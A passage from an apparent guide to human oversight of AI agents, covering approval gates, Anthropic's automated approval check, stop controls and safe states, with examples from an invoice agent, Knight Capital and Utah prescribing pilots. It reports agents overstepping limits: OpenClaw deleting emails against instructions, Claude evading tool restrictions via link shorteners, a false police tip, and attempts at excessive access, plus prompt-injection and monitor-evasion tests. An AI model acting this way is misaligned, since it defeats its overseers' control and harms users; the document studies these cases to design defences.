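|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Small | Yes | Sample later |
| Email a supplier about a missing delivery note | Small | No | Automated check |
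| Put a supplier's payments on hold | Moderate | Yes, until the due date | Notice to the clerk |
| Pay €150 to a long-standing account | Small | Usually | Fixed limit, sample later |
| Pay €18,400 | Serious | Rarely | Approval gate |
| Save a new account number | Serious | Yes, until the next payment | Approval gate |
| Raise its own payment limit | Serious | Only if someone notices | No permission at all |

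The email shows that irreversibility alone isn't enough to justify a gate. Nobody can unsend it, but a mistaken one costs an apology.

Many actions are reversible only for a while. If the wholesaler pays its suppliers every Friday, someone has to correct a wrong account number before then. In practice an action is reversible only if someone is likely to notice the mistake while they can still undo it. A deployer can often give people more time to do so. The wholesaler could hold the first payment to any new account for five days and write to the supplier at its old address in the meantime. Programmers get the same benefit from version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file. Anthropic's automated approval lets an agent edit files inside the project without any check, because a person can review those edits and restore the old version.

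Some actions, such as an agent switching off logging or editing its own permissions, do no immediate harm but weaken the controls that would catch a later mistake. A deployer that scores only immediate harm will rate these actions as safe. Anthropic's check has a separate group of rules that block them.

If the wholesaler gates only individual payments above €2,000, an agent can send five payments of €1,900 to the same supplier without waiting for approval. The payments may be legitimate, since the supplier may have sent five invoices, but the gate should count the weekly total.

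Sorting actions by whether they need approval makes the clerk's job manageable. Suppose the agent handles 600 invoices a month and takes five actions for each. If the clerk had to approve all 3,000 actions, at 30 seconds each, it would take 25 hours. If only the 12 changes of bank details and the 30 largest payments needed approval, the clerk could spend ten minutes on each, long enough to ring the supplier, and finish in seven hours.

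### Approving a plan, an action or a finished result

A person can approve an agent's plan, a single action, or its finished work. Claude Code asks for the first two. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its users approve 97% of the permission prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans.

People evidently read plans. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and the user usually has an opinion about how the work should go. But a user may reject a plan because it omits a feature they want, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people notice danger. Agents also depart from their plans. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing records tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after its upload to an internal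 drive failed. A careful person could have approved either plan. Anthropic's automated check stopped both actions.

Approving an action lets a person prevent such a mistake before it happens, and the request can state exactly what will happen. But there are many requests, and each one shows little context. A command to delete a folder may be a harmless clean-up or a disaster, depending on what the agent did ten steps earlier.

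An operator can check a finished result against outside evidence, which is usually impossible halfway through the work. Reviewing at the end offers no protection if the agent has already sent the money, but it can be an excellent gate if the work has no effect until somebody releases it. At Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, agents run overnight with automated approval, and engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. Mistakes made overnight matter only if an engineer accepts them.

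The wholesaler can use the same arrangement. The agent prepares all of Friday's payments without stopping, but it has no permission to send them. The clerk sees the whole list, with any changed account numbers at the top, and releases it. A deployer still needs a gate on each action when there is no such holding area, as with an email or a deletion.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. An approval rate alone can't show that, so the company also had a dangerous request planted among ordinary ones.

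Anthropic ran the study through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 15.8%). Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89% (87% to 91%). The company also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

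| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most to a deployer that wants to use both the software check and a human reviewer. The check let through 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, about 5%. Adding a tester after the check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that got past the software also seem to have been harder for people to catch.

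Approval fatigue also appears in the results. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Still, we would expect such a drop from the research on rare targets and wandering minds.

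Testers who had answered few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't account for most of the misses. Cutting requests from 50 a session to five may raise the share of dangerous commands that operators reject from 5% to 17%, which is still very low. The requests themselves also have to improve, for example by stating what the command would delete and whether a backup exists.

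It is unclear how far these figures apply to people at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose, and they may have reasonably assumed that a test environment contained nothing worth protecting. A developer whose own database is at risk would presumably check more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic also sells the product that contains the automated check and benefits when customers let agents run for longer.

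These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 13.6%, but reversing the result would take a much larger error than they suggest. Even if people did four times as well on their own projects, they would catch only 54%, far fewer than the check catches.

Anthropic's data on real work are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 (a reversible change on the user's own machine) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). An action graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. Users were not randomly assigned to an approval method, and people who choose automated approval may give their agents different work.

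### Letting software approve

In Anthropic's auto mode, a language model approves or blocks each proposed action in place of the user. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. A fast first pass outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a second pass reasons at more length and can reverse the decision.

In the engineering post's data on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, adding the second pass cut the share of harmless actions wrongly stopped from 8.5% to 0.4%. This low rate also shows that the check didn't catch 89% of the testers' commands just by blocking nearly everything. However, in 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, adding the second pass raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for both passes could be between about 9% and 30%.

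When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask a person. Under Anthropic's rules, the check is meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Outside testers have found weaknesses too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks to test the check, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same generation of models with no check, so the result is stronger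 evidence of the models' own resistance than of the value of automated approval.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe. He objects that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a helper program before it runs the tests. The helper program steals the user's data, but the command looks like ordinary preparation, and Willison does not see how any version of auto mode could stop it.

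Most people would approve that command too, so the example doesn't support going back to manual approval. Willison instead concludes that agents should run without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Who approved the download matters much less if the agent can't reach anything worth stealing.

The seriousness of the check's 11% miss rate depends on which commands get through. Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 dangerous commands a year. People who performed like the testers would let about 86 through, and the check would let 11 through. That is a great improvement if each of the 11 can be fixed by spending an afternoon restoring files, but if one deletes the only copy of the customer database, blocking the other 89 will do little to make up for the loss.

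Anthropic also still advises its customers to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on). The engineering post even calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. The finding that people caught 13.6% slightly weakens the case for this advice. The advice makes sense only if carefully reviewing a few important actions works much better than what the testers did, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

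### Should people keep the irreversible decisions?

On one view, automated checks and fixed limits should replace approval of single actions. People asked to approve everything soon stop reading the requests, and everyone later in the process wrongly assumes that somebody checked. Automated checks apply the same test to every request, however many there are. A fixed limit, such as a bank's refusal of any transfer above €10,000 from the agent's account, works even when staff are too busy to pay attention.

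On the other view, a person must make every irreversible decision. An automated check may make the same mistakes as the agent, and in Anthropic's description of how it built auto mode, the check was itself a Claude model. A person may also have information that the software lacks, and can answer for the result.

The two views overlap more than their advocates sometimes suggest. Neither requires a person to approve each file edit, and both are compatible with a bank limit. They differ over actions like the €18,400 payment, where the potential harm is serious and the software may well be more accurate than a distracted clerk.

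For those actions, the gate's value depends almost entirely on what the clerk does. Suppose an automated check misses 11% of forged changes of bank details. If the clerk catches only 5% of those, as the testers did, about 10.5% of the forgeries still get through. If the clerk rings the supplier each time and catches 80%, 2.2% get through.

The evidence against routine approval is strong, and a deployer that relies on it should stop. People may still be useful at a gate they meet twice a day, with time to make a phone call, because they can bring outside evidence. A deployer that can't give them the time or the means to get that evidence would do better to lower the agent's limits.

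### Working at a gate, and the pull towards blanket permissions

An operator who receives a request should read the proposed action before the agent's reasons for it, because reading the reasons first can bias the operator's judgment. The operator should then verify the fact that the decision depends on and approve only the proposed action. If the evidence isn't available, the operator should refuse for now, even if nothing shows that the request is bad.

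This is slow, and the software usually offers a quicker way. Next to "approve" there is often a button that means "don't ask again". Anthropic reports how many Claude Code users have taken such offers:

- 62% have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer, or have used the mode that turns off all permission prompts.
- 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode.
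- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some shell commands run without approval.

Many of those rules are much broader than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which can delete files or send them elsewhere as easily as a shell command can. It isn't entirely clear whether these percentages refer to all active users or only to those who wrote a rule. If they refer to all active users, almost half have in effect given the agent blanket permission. If they refer only to those who wrote a rule, about a quarter of all active users have. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

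Developers switch off approval prompts because the prompts interrupt them dozens or hundreds of times a day, mostly over harmless commands. Anthropic found that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, which suggests how much the interruptions slow people down, although keener users may have adopted it first. A developer who switches the prompts off saves time immediately, while any damage comes later and may affect someone else. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks completely.

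If operators keep asking for blanket permission, the deployer probably has too many gates. It can remove the ones on harmless actions, so that operators see requests only for actions that could do harm. It can also take the choice of blanket permission away from individual operators. Zhou and colleagues describe permission settings in layers, where an organisation's rules override those of a project or a user. The wholesaler could let clerks choose how the agent sorts its email but give nobody the option of "don't ask again" for bank details. Similarly, auto mode ignores a user's broadest permissions while it is on, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

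Operators also get round gates in less visible ways. A finance manager going on holiday may lend a colleague a password, and the record will then show an approval by someone who never saw the request. Or a clerk may approve everything just before five o'clock because the suppliers are waiting. A deployer can prevent some of this by naming a deputy with the authority to approve requests and by accepting that a payment will sometimes be a day late. It should not rate clerks on how quickly they clear the queue. The deployer needs to plant errors among the requests to tell good judgment from a habit of approving, because the approval rate can be the same in both cases.

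### A gate that loosens in stages

A deployer may prefer to gate every action at first and relax as the system proves reliable. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. Under a one-year pilot that runs until 5 October 2027, an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

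| Stage | What the physician does | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Approval gate |
| 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them | Review after the fact |
| Later patients | Reviews a sample each week | Sampling |

The gate disappears after the first stage, and patients then depend mainly on fixed limits. The system can choose only from treatments that people have approved in advance, and it can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. Most mistakes should also be reversible, since a patient whose skin reacts badly can stop using a cream. This seems a reasonable place for a regulator to start testing whether an AI system can prescribe alone.

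Utah's permission meets most of the conditions of a valid approval. The Utah Department of Commerce's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), covers only the services in a written proposal and lasts twelve months. All parties must sign any change to the proposal. However, the state may lack some of the authority it needs. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

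Suppose the physician finds no errors among the first 100 prescriptions. If the system makes errors at a rate *p*, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of *n* cases in a row without an error is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the value of *p* that gives such a record a 5% chance. This is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

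| Cases without an error | Error rates the record rules out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | Above about 3% |
| 250 | Above about 1.2% |
| 500 | Above about 0.6% |

A first stage with no mistakes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A system that gets 1% of prescriptions wrong has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in its first 100. Even after 500 prescriptions with no mistakes, the error rate could still be just under 0.6%, which would mean nearly 60 wrong prescriptions among the next 10,000 patients.

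The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every error. If the physician notices only half, 100 apparently clean cases rule out only error rates above about 6%. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. A physician who disagreed with 4% would object to about four of the first 100 prescriptions on average, and the chance of no objections would be less than 2%. A disagreement doesn't always mean the system made an error, because two dermatologists may prefer different creams. But if the first stage ended without an objection, someone should check how the physician was reviewing before crediting the software.

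An earlier Utah pilot covers more serious drugs. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used an AI system to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, explains that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which about 10% go to a random safety review. Counting each class separately is sensible, because a good record with blood-pressure tablets is little evidence that the system can renew insulin prescriptions safely.

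Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter making that recommendation, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In May the consumer group Public Citizen also wrote to the state, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in staged designs like these.

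In the later stages, a 10% sample leaves nine out of ten wrong renewals unread, so it can estimate the error rate but can't protect most of the patients who receive a wrong prescription. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one error can do, and a wrong dose of a diabetes drug can do far more than a wrong acne cream. There is a stronger case for keeping the gate permanently on some classes of drug than for keeping it on all of them a little longer.

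The wholesaler could loosen its gates in the same way for ordinary payments, which are frequent enough to give it 500 cases within a month. It should restart the count whenever the provider changes the model, because the old record is for a different system. This approach would work less well for the gate on bank details, because at 12 changes a month, 300 cases would take more than two years to collect. And if none of the 300 was a forgery, a clean record would show only that the agent handles honest suppliers well.

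## Overrides and stop controls

Many actions have no approval gate, and operators sometimes approve what they should have refused, so they need ways to intervene later. They can override a particular output or action while the system keeps running, or use a stop control to halt the system.

### Five ways to intervene

Operators can override an AI system by disregarding its output, replacing that output or reversing an action the system has taken. They can stop the system by pausing it or shutting it down. People say "override it" or "switch it off" about all five acts, although their effects are quite different.

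| Act | Who may do it | How fast it must work | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard an output | Anyone who would otherwise rely on it | Before anyone uses the output | The output, still on file |
| Replace an output | Someone with authority over that decision | Before anyone uses the output | Two answers, one of them wrong |
| Reverse an action | Someone able to make the opposite change, often outside the company | Before other people or systems act on the result | Both changes, and whatever happened in between |
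| Pause the system | Any operator | Before the next harmful action | A half-finished task and an agent that still has its access |
| Shut the system down | Any operator in an emergency | Before the next harmful action | Unfinished work, without the agent's working memory |

An output that the operator disregards can still mislead someone else. Suppose the wholesaler's agent flags an invoice as a duplicate, but the clerk knows that the supplier delivered the same order twice, so he or she ignores the flag and pays. If the flag stays on the screen, a colleague may later ask the supplier for the money back, so the clerk should clear it or add a note beside it.

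A replacement may not last either. If the clerk corrects a tax number and the agent rereads the original invoice that night, it may put the wrong number back. The ledger has to mark the field as corrected by a person and refuse the agent's changes to it. (Whether such corrections improve accuracy on average depends on the break-even condition for review.)

Reversing an action means taking a new one, which can also be wrong. The clerk can retype a supplier's old account number in seconds, but if the supplier has changed banks, the old number is now wrong. The clerk can't reverse a payment. Only the bank can try to recall it, and the bank may need the recipient's consent.

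A paused agent keeps its place in the task, its queue of work and its access to other systems, so anyone who presses "resume" puts it straight back to work. Pausing is convenient when the operator has a question that a phone call will settle. Shutting the agent down ends the program and loses anything the agent had not yet saved to a file or database. Shutdown suits cases where the agent is doing harm or nobody understands what it is doing.

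Some common ways of trying to stop an agent leave it running. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, closing the laptop only stops the operator from seeing what it does. Setting its payment limit to zero halts payments, but it can still edit supplier records. Changing its password may not log it out, because many systems let an open session continue until it expires. Even shutting the agent down doesn't cancel transfers it has already scheduled with the bank.

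### The safe state

A halted system is in a safe state if it does no further harm and leaves nothing dangerous half done. Standing still is usually safe for a train, so engineers design its brakes to apply when the air pressure fails. An aircraft in flight has to land before it can stop safely. For most office agents, how safe it is to stop depends on what they are doing when the stop command arrives.

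Suppose the wholesaler's agent is sending a run of 60 payments and the clerk stops it after the thirty-seventh. Restarting the run from the beginning would pay 37 suppliers twice, and assuming that it finished would leave 23 unpaid. The thirty-eighth payment may be worse, because the agent could have sent it to the bank without yet recording it in the ledger, so anyone checking the ledger would have no reason to think that the money has gone.

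The provider can prevent most of this by giving each payment a unique reference, which the bank uses to reject a repeat. The agent can also record the start of each payment before sending it and the finish afterwards. After a stop, the clerk has to ask the bank about only the one payment with a recorded start and no recorded finish.

A half-finished database migration can do harm for longer, because the old and new systems each look fine when somebody checks them separately. Suppose an agent is moving 9,000 supplier records to a new system and halts after 4,000. The payments program reads the new system, but clerks still enter corrections in the old one. If one of those 4,000 suppliers reports a new account number, a clerk saves it in the old system and the money keeps going to the previous account.

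The standard way for databases to avoid half-finished changes is the transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If the power fails midway, the database discards the unfinished group. But a transaction can't undo anything outside the database, such as an email or a bank transfer, so an agent that mixes database changes with outside actions needs points in its work where it can stop cleanly.

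An operator can halt a task at once or at the next clean stopping point. The operator should compare the harm of finishing the current piece of work with the harm of abandoning it. If the payment run contains forged account numbers, the clerk should halt it immediately, because half-recorded payments are much better than 23 more transfers. If the migration is merely slow, the clerk can let it finish the current batch. The deployer should offer both kinds of halt and decide in advance which to use for each kind of task, because a clerk under pressure can't be expected to know how the database handles an interruption.

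A safe state also stays safe only for a limited time. Halting the invoice agent does no harm on Wednesday, but by Friday suppliers are waiting for their money, and a week later some may refuse to deliver. Somebody has to be able to do the urgent work by hand while the agent is stopped.

### Stopping the invoice agent

In a variation on the earlier example, an agent misreads a redesigned invoice whose layout is shared by a group of related suppliers. The clerk's approval gate covers bank detail changes made one at a time, but the agent has been using an import tool that nobody thought to gate. It has overwritten an account number about every four minutes since nine o'clock on Thursday. The clerk notices at eleven, the day before the wholesaler pays its suppliers.

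1. **Halt new actions.** The clerk presses the stop button and cancels any transfers waiting at the bank. Looking for the cause can wait.
2. **Withdraw the agent's credentials.** Someone with administrator rights disables its logins to the ledger, the bank and the mailbox, and ends its open sessions. This covers any subagents it started, and it still works if the stop button failed.
3. **Preserve the logs.** The administrator copies the trace, the ledger's history of changes and the bank's list of payments. Nobody reinstalls or updates the agent until this is done, since an update may erase the evidence.
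4. **Establish what was done.** The clerk sorts the agent's actions into those that took effect, those that didn't and those that are still uncertain.
5. **Reverse it.** The clerk restores the right account numbers, starting with suppliers due for payment on Friday, and asks the bank to recall any money already sent.
6. **Restart only on a named person's decision.** The finance director, say, decides when the agent may work again and signs for it.

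The order of the first two steps matters most. If the clerk corrects account numbers while the agent is still running, the agent may overwrite them again, and if the clerk investigates first, the damage keeps growing during the investigation.

For the fourth step, the clerk should use the ledger and the bank's records rather than the agent's summary. The clerk should also search back to the first wrong action. If the new layout appeared on Tuesday, a clerk who checks only Thursday's changes will miss those made on Tuesday and Wednesday.

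Restoring last night's backup in the fifth step would remove the agent's mistakes along with every correct entry anyone made on Thursday morning. Undoing only the agent's changes takes longer, but it is usually possible if the ledger records who made each change, which is a good reason to give the agent its own login.

The person most inconvenienced by the halt should not decide on the restart. Whoever does decide needs to know what caused the fault, what has changed since and how anyone would notice a recurrence. Here the import tool needs at least a gate. The director might also stop the agent from sending payments for a week while the clerk checks its readings of the new layout against the invoices.

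### Why the system's cooperation is not enough

The damage before a halt depends on three delays. Somebody has to notice the problem, decide to stop the system and wait for the stop to take effect. If harm accumulates at a steady rate *h*, the total is

*h* × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect).

In the example, the agent had overwritten about 30 account numbers when the clerk noticed after two hours. If the clerk then took 20 minutes to decide and the stop took one minute, the total would be about 35. A faster stop button would make almost no difference in this case, though stopping speed is critical in others.

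In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, gave OpenClaw access to her main inbox. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that manages email, calendars and travel. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to delete, but "don't action until I tell you to." It had followed this arrangement for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from the real one.

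Yue saw what was happening and tried and failed to stop the agent from her phone. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her as saying, "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb." The agent was running on that computer and stopped only when she ended all its processes there.

She said the larger inbox had filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. When that happens, the harness condenses the earlier part of the session, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

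Yue's original instruction was a request in a prompt, with no approval gate to enforce it, and her attempts to stop the agent had the same weakness. A chat message can halt an agent only if the harness passes it to the model in time and the model acts on it. The fault that makes the stop necessary may also prevent one of those steps. For example, the agent may be in the middle of a long series of tool calls, or its context may contain an attacker's instruction to ignore the user.

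3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* adds that readers told Yue afterwards that OpenClaw is hard-coded to halt when it receives a plain "stop" message. If they were right, the software could have halted the agent without the model's cooperation. But a control that depends on one exact word is a poor one if a director of alignment can fail to find it while an agent is deleting her emails. Stop drills are meant to teach operators where the stop control is before they need it.

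To compare stop controls, a deployer can list what has to work for each one:

| Control | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A message telling the agent to stop | The model receiving the message and acting on it |
| A stop button in the agent's software | The harness |
| Ending the program on its computer | Access to that computer |
| Disabling the agent's logins | The ledger, the bank and the other systems it uses |

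Only the message depends on the model. Disabling the logins is the most robust method, because it works even if another copy of the agent is running somewhere nobody has thought of. It can be slow, though, if the agent has a dozen logins and one administrator manages them all. The wholesaler could give the clerk one button that halts the agent through the harness and disables its logins at the same time. The clerk should be able to use the button from a phone.

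IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that, in its apology after the incident, the agent admitted breaking the rule and promised that this wouldn't happen again. The promise is no reason to restart the agent, because in a later session the model works from whatever text the harness supplies, which may not include the promise. Even if it does, a long enough session could push the promise out of the context window, as apparently happened with the instruction.

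Providers can make models less likely to resist a stop. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), published in September 2026, requires the company's in-house models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The 37-page document is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

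Training a model to accept shutdown usefully complements an external control. An agent that can run commands could try to finish its task by restarting a program that the operator has just ended or by handing the remaining work to another agent. A model trained to accept shutdown should do this less often, which gives the operator more time. Claude has shown a tendency to work around obstacles. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which it got past a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and others in which it used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool.

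But the code can't replace the external control. It was still a draft in September, Microsoft had not yet used it in training, and it covers only Microsoft's own models. Even a model that always obeyed a stop order would have to receive it first. A deployer should design the stop control as if the model might produce any text, and treat good behaviour as extra protection.

### Knight Capital and the kill function

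Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after its automated system for sending share orders to the market malfunctioned on 1 August 2012, even though people were watching it. The system contained no modern AI, but it acted by itself and very quickly. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure.

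Over the previous days, Knight had installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that turned it on. When the market opened, the old function began sending orders without counting the shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, the router made over 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

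Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up at the opening. Their monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, and it didn't show account limits, so viewers had to know them. One account exceeded its $2 million limit, but nothing halted the orders. Knight also had no procedure for staff to follow in such an incident. The router stayed connected to the market while the technology team looked for the cause.

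One attempted repair was to remove the new code from the seven servers that had it, a natural guess because that code was the most recent change. Those servers had been working correctly, but without the new code they also ran the old function, and the bad orders multiplied.

The team had tried to reverse a change before halting the system. If they had disconnected the router first, the same wrong guess would have cost nothing. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop. Some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they passed a loss limit, but the router had no similar control.

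The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, although it did not build up evenly. When the router stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it had not meant to sell. Price movements could still cost the firm money, so it was not in a safe state until it had closed those positions.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

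The EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must have direct access to the kill functionality or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

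A kill function used in the first minute would have prevented most of Knight's loss if it had also stopped the router from sending more orders. Cancelling the waiting orders alone would have helped only for an instant, and a kill function does not reverse completed trades. The same regulation therefore requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the triggering event, and a response process that includes, where necessary, an orderly withdrawal from the market.

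Still, Knight's staff could have disconnected the router that morning without any special function. They lacked a rule requiring them to do so before they understood the problem. For the invoice agent, such a rule could be that the clerk stops the agent whenever two suppliers' account numbers have changed without a phone call. The clerk can apply this rule without knowing anything about invoice layouts.

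### Noticing that something is wrong

Knight had also received a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error in it. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety research, list interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing an agent's risks. Separating them makes sense because a deployer can have an excellent stop control but nobody watching the agent.

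Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives this difference less weight than Anthropic does, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are fair, because the rate nearly doubles but rises by only four interruptions per 100 turns. These users have also given up most of their chances to refuse an action beforehand. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the move towards automatic approval may reflect users configuring the product to their liking.

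Turn length probably matters more for noticing problems. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same study, gives a median of 45 seconds, short enough for a person to watch in full. But the longest turns, the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Hardly anyone will watch a screen attentively for 45 minutes, and operators of overnight agents don't watch at all, so they need a system that alerts them.

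On 18 July 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on the police department's site for unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there, saying it might have information about a case.

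The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Ava Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the submission, so most of the delay seems to have been in noticing it rather than in deciding whom to tell.

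A stop button could hardly have prevented this, because submitting a form takes only a moment. If Anthropic had detected the mistake promptly, it could have withdrawn the tip the same day. Instead, a spam filter unconnected to Anthropic kept the tip from reaching a detective. Anthropic judged that this case and the others in its report had minimal real-world impact, which is true of the outcome. But that doesn't show the monitoring was adequate, since a tip that got past the filter would presumably have stayed with investigators for just as long before anyone corrected it.

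Automated checks can reduce the time it takes to notice a problem. Anthropic has since described a classifier that checks for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting access to the internet. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This addresses all three delays. But an automatic check finds only what its designers thought of, and this one might not have caught the police tip, because the model in that test was supposed to be using real websites.

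Simple counts can catch problems whose cause nobody predicted. Knight's router took in 212 orders and sent out several million, and the SEC suggested that Knight could have compared the two counts. The wholesaler in the earlier example normally sees about 12 changes of bank details a month. If the ledger had paused the agent after the third change in one day, the agent would have stopped within about a quarter of an hour, before the clerk noticed anything. Such a limit will sometimes pause the agent when the changes are legitimate, such as when several suppliers merge, but a ten-minute pause does little harm.

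For slower problems, the clerk could get a daily list of everything the agent did outside the company, such as emails sent, forms submitted and payments made. The mail server and the bank should supply the list. A clerk who read it would probably have spotted a message to the police.

### Why operators hesitate, and how to protect them

An operator who notices a problem may still not stop the system. A similar problem occurs in aviation, where airline rules tell crews to abandon a landing and go around if the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before touchdown. The Flight Safety Foundation, an international non-profit, reported in 2017 that crews continued to land in about 97% of such cases, even though they were trained professionals with a clear rule and their own lives at stake. Nearly all those landings ended well, so crews learned that carrying on is usually fine.

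An operator at a desk has further reasons to wait before stopping a system. A stop disrupts work immediately and visibly, but nobody can point to the harm it prevents because that harm never happens. The clerk who halts the agent on payment day has to explain the delay to the suppliers, but can blame the software if it keeps running and things go wrong. Some operators also doubt their own judgment when a system has been right for months, or think they need a manager's permission to stop it.

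The expected-loss rule for checks also applies to stops. Stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a serious problem, multiplied by the loss that a stop would prevent, exceeds the cost of stopping. If a stop costs €300 in manual work and could prevent a loss of €18,400, the clerk should stop the agent when the chance of a serious problem is above about 1.6%. Stopping at a 2% chance is therefore justified, even though 49 of every 50 such stops would turn out to be unnecessary.

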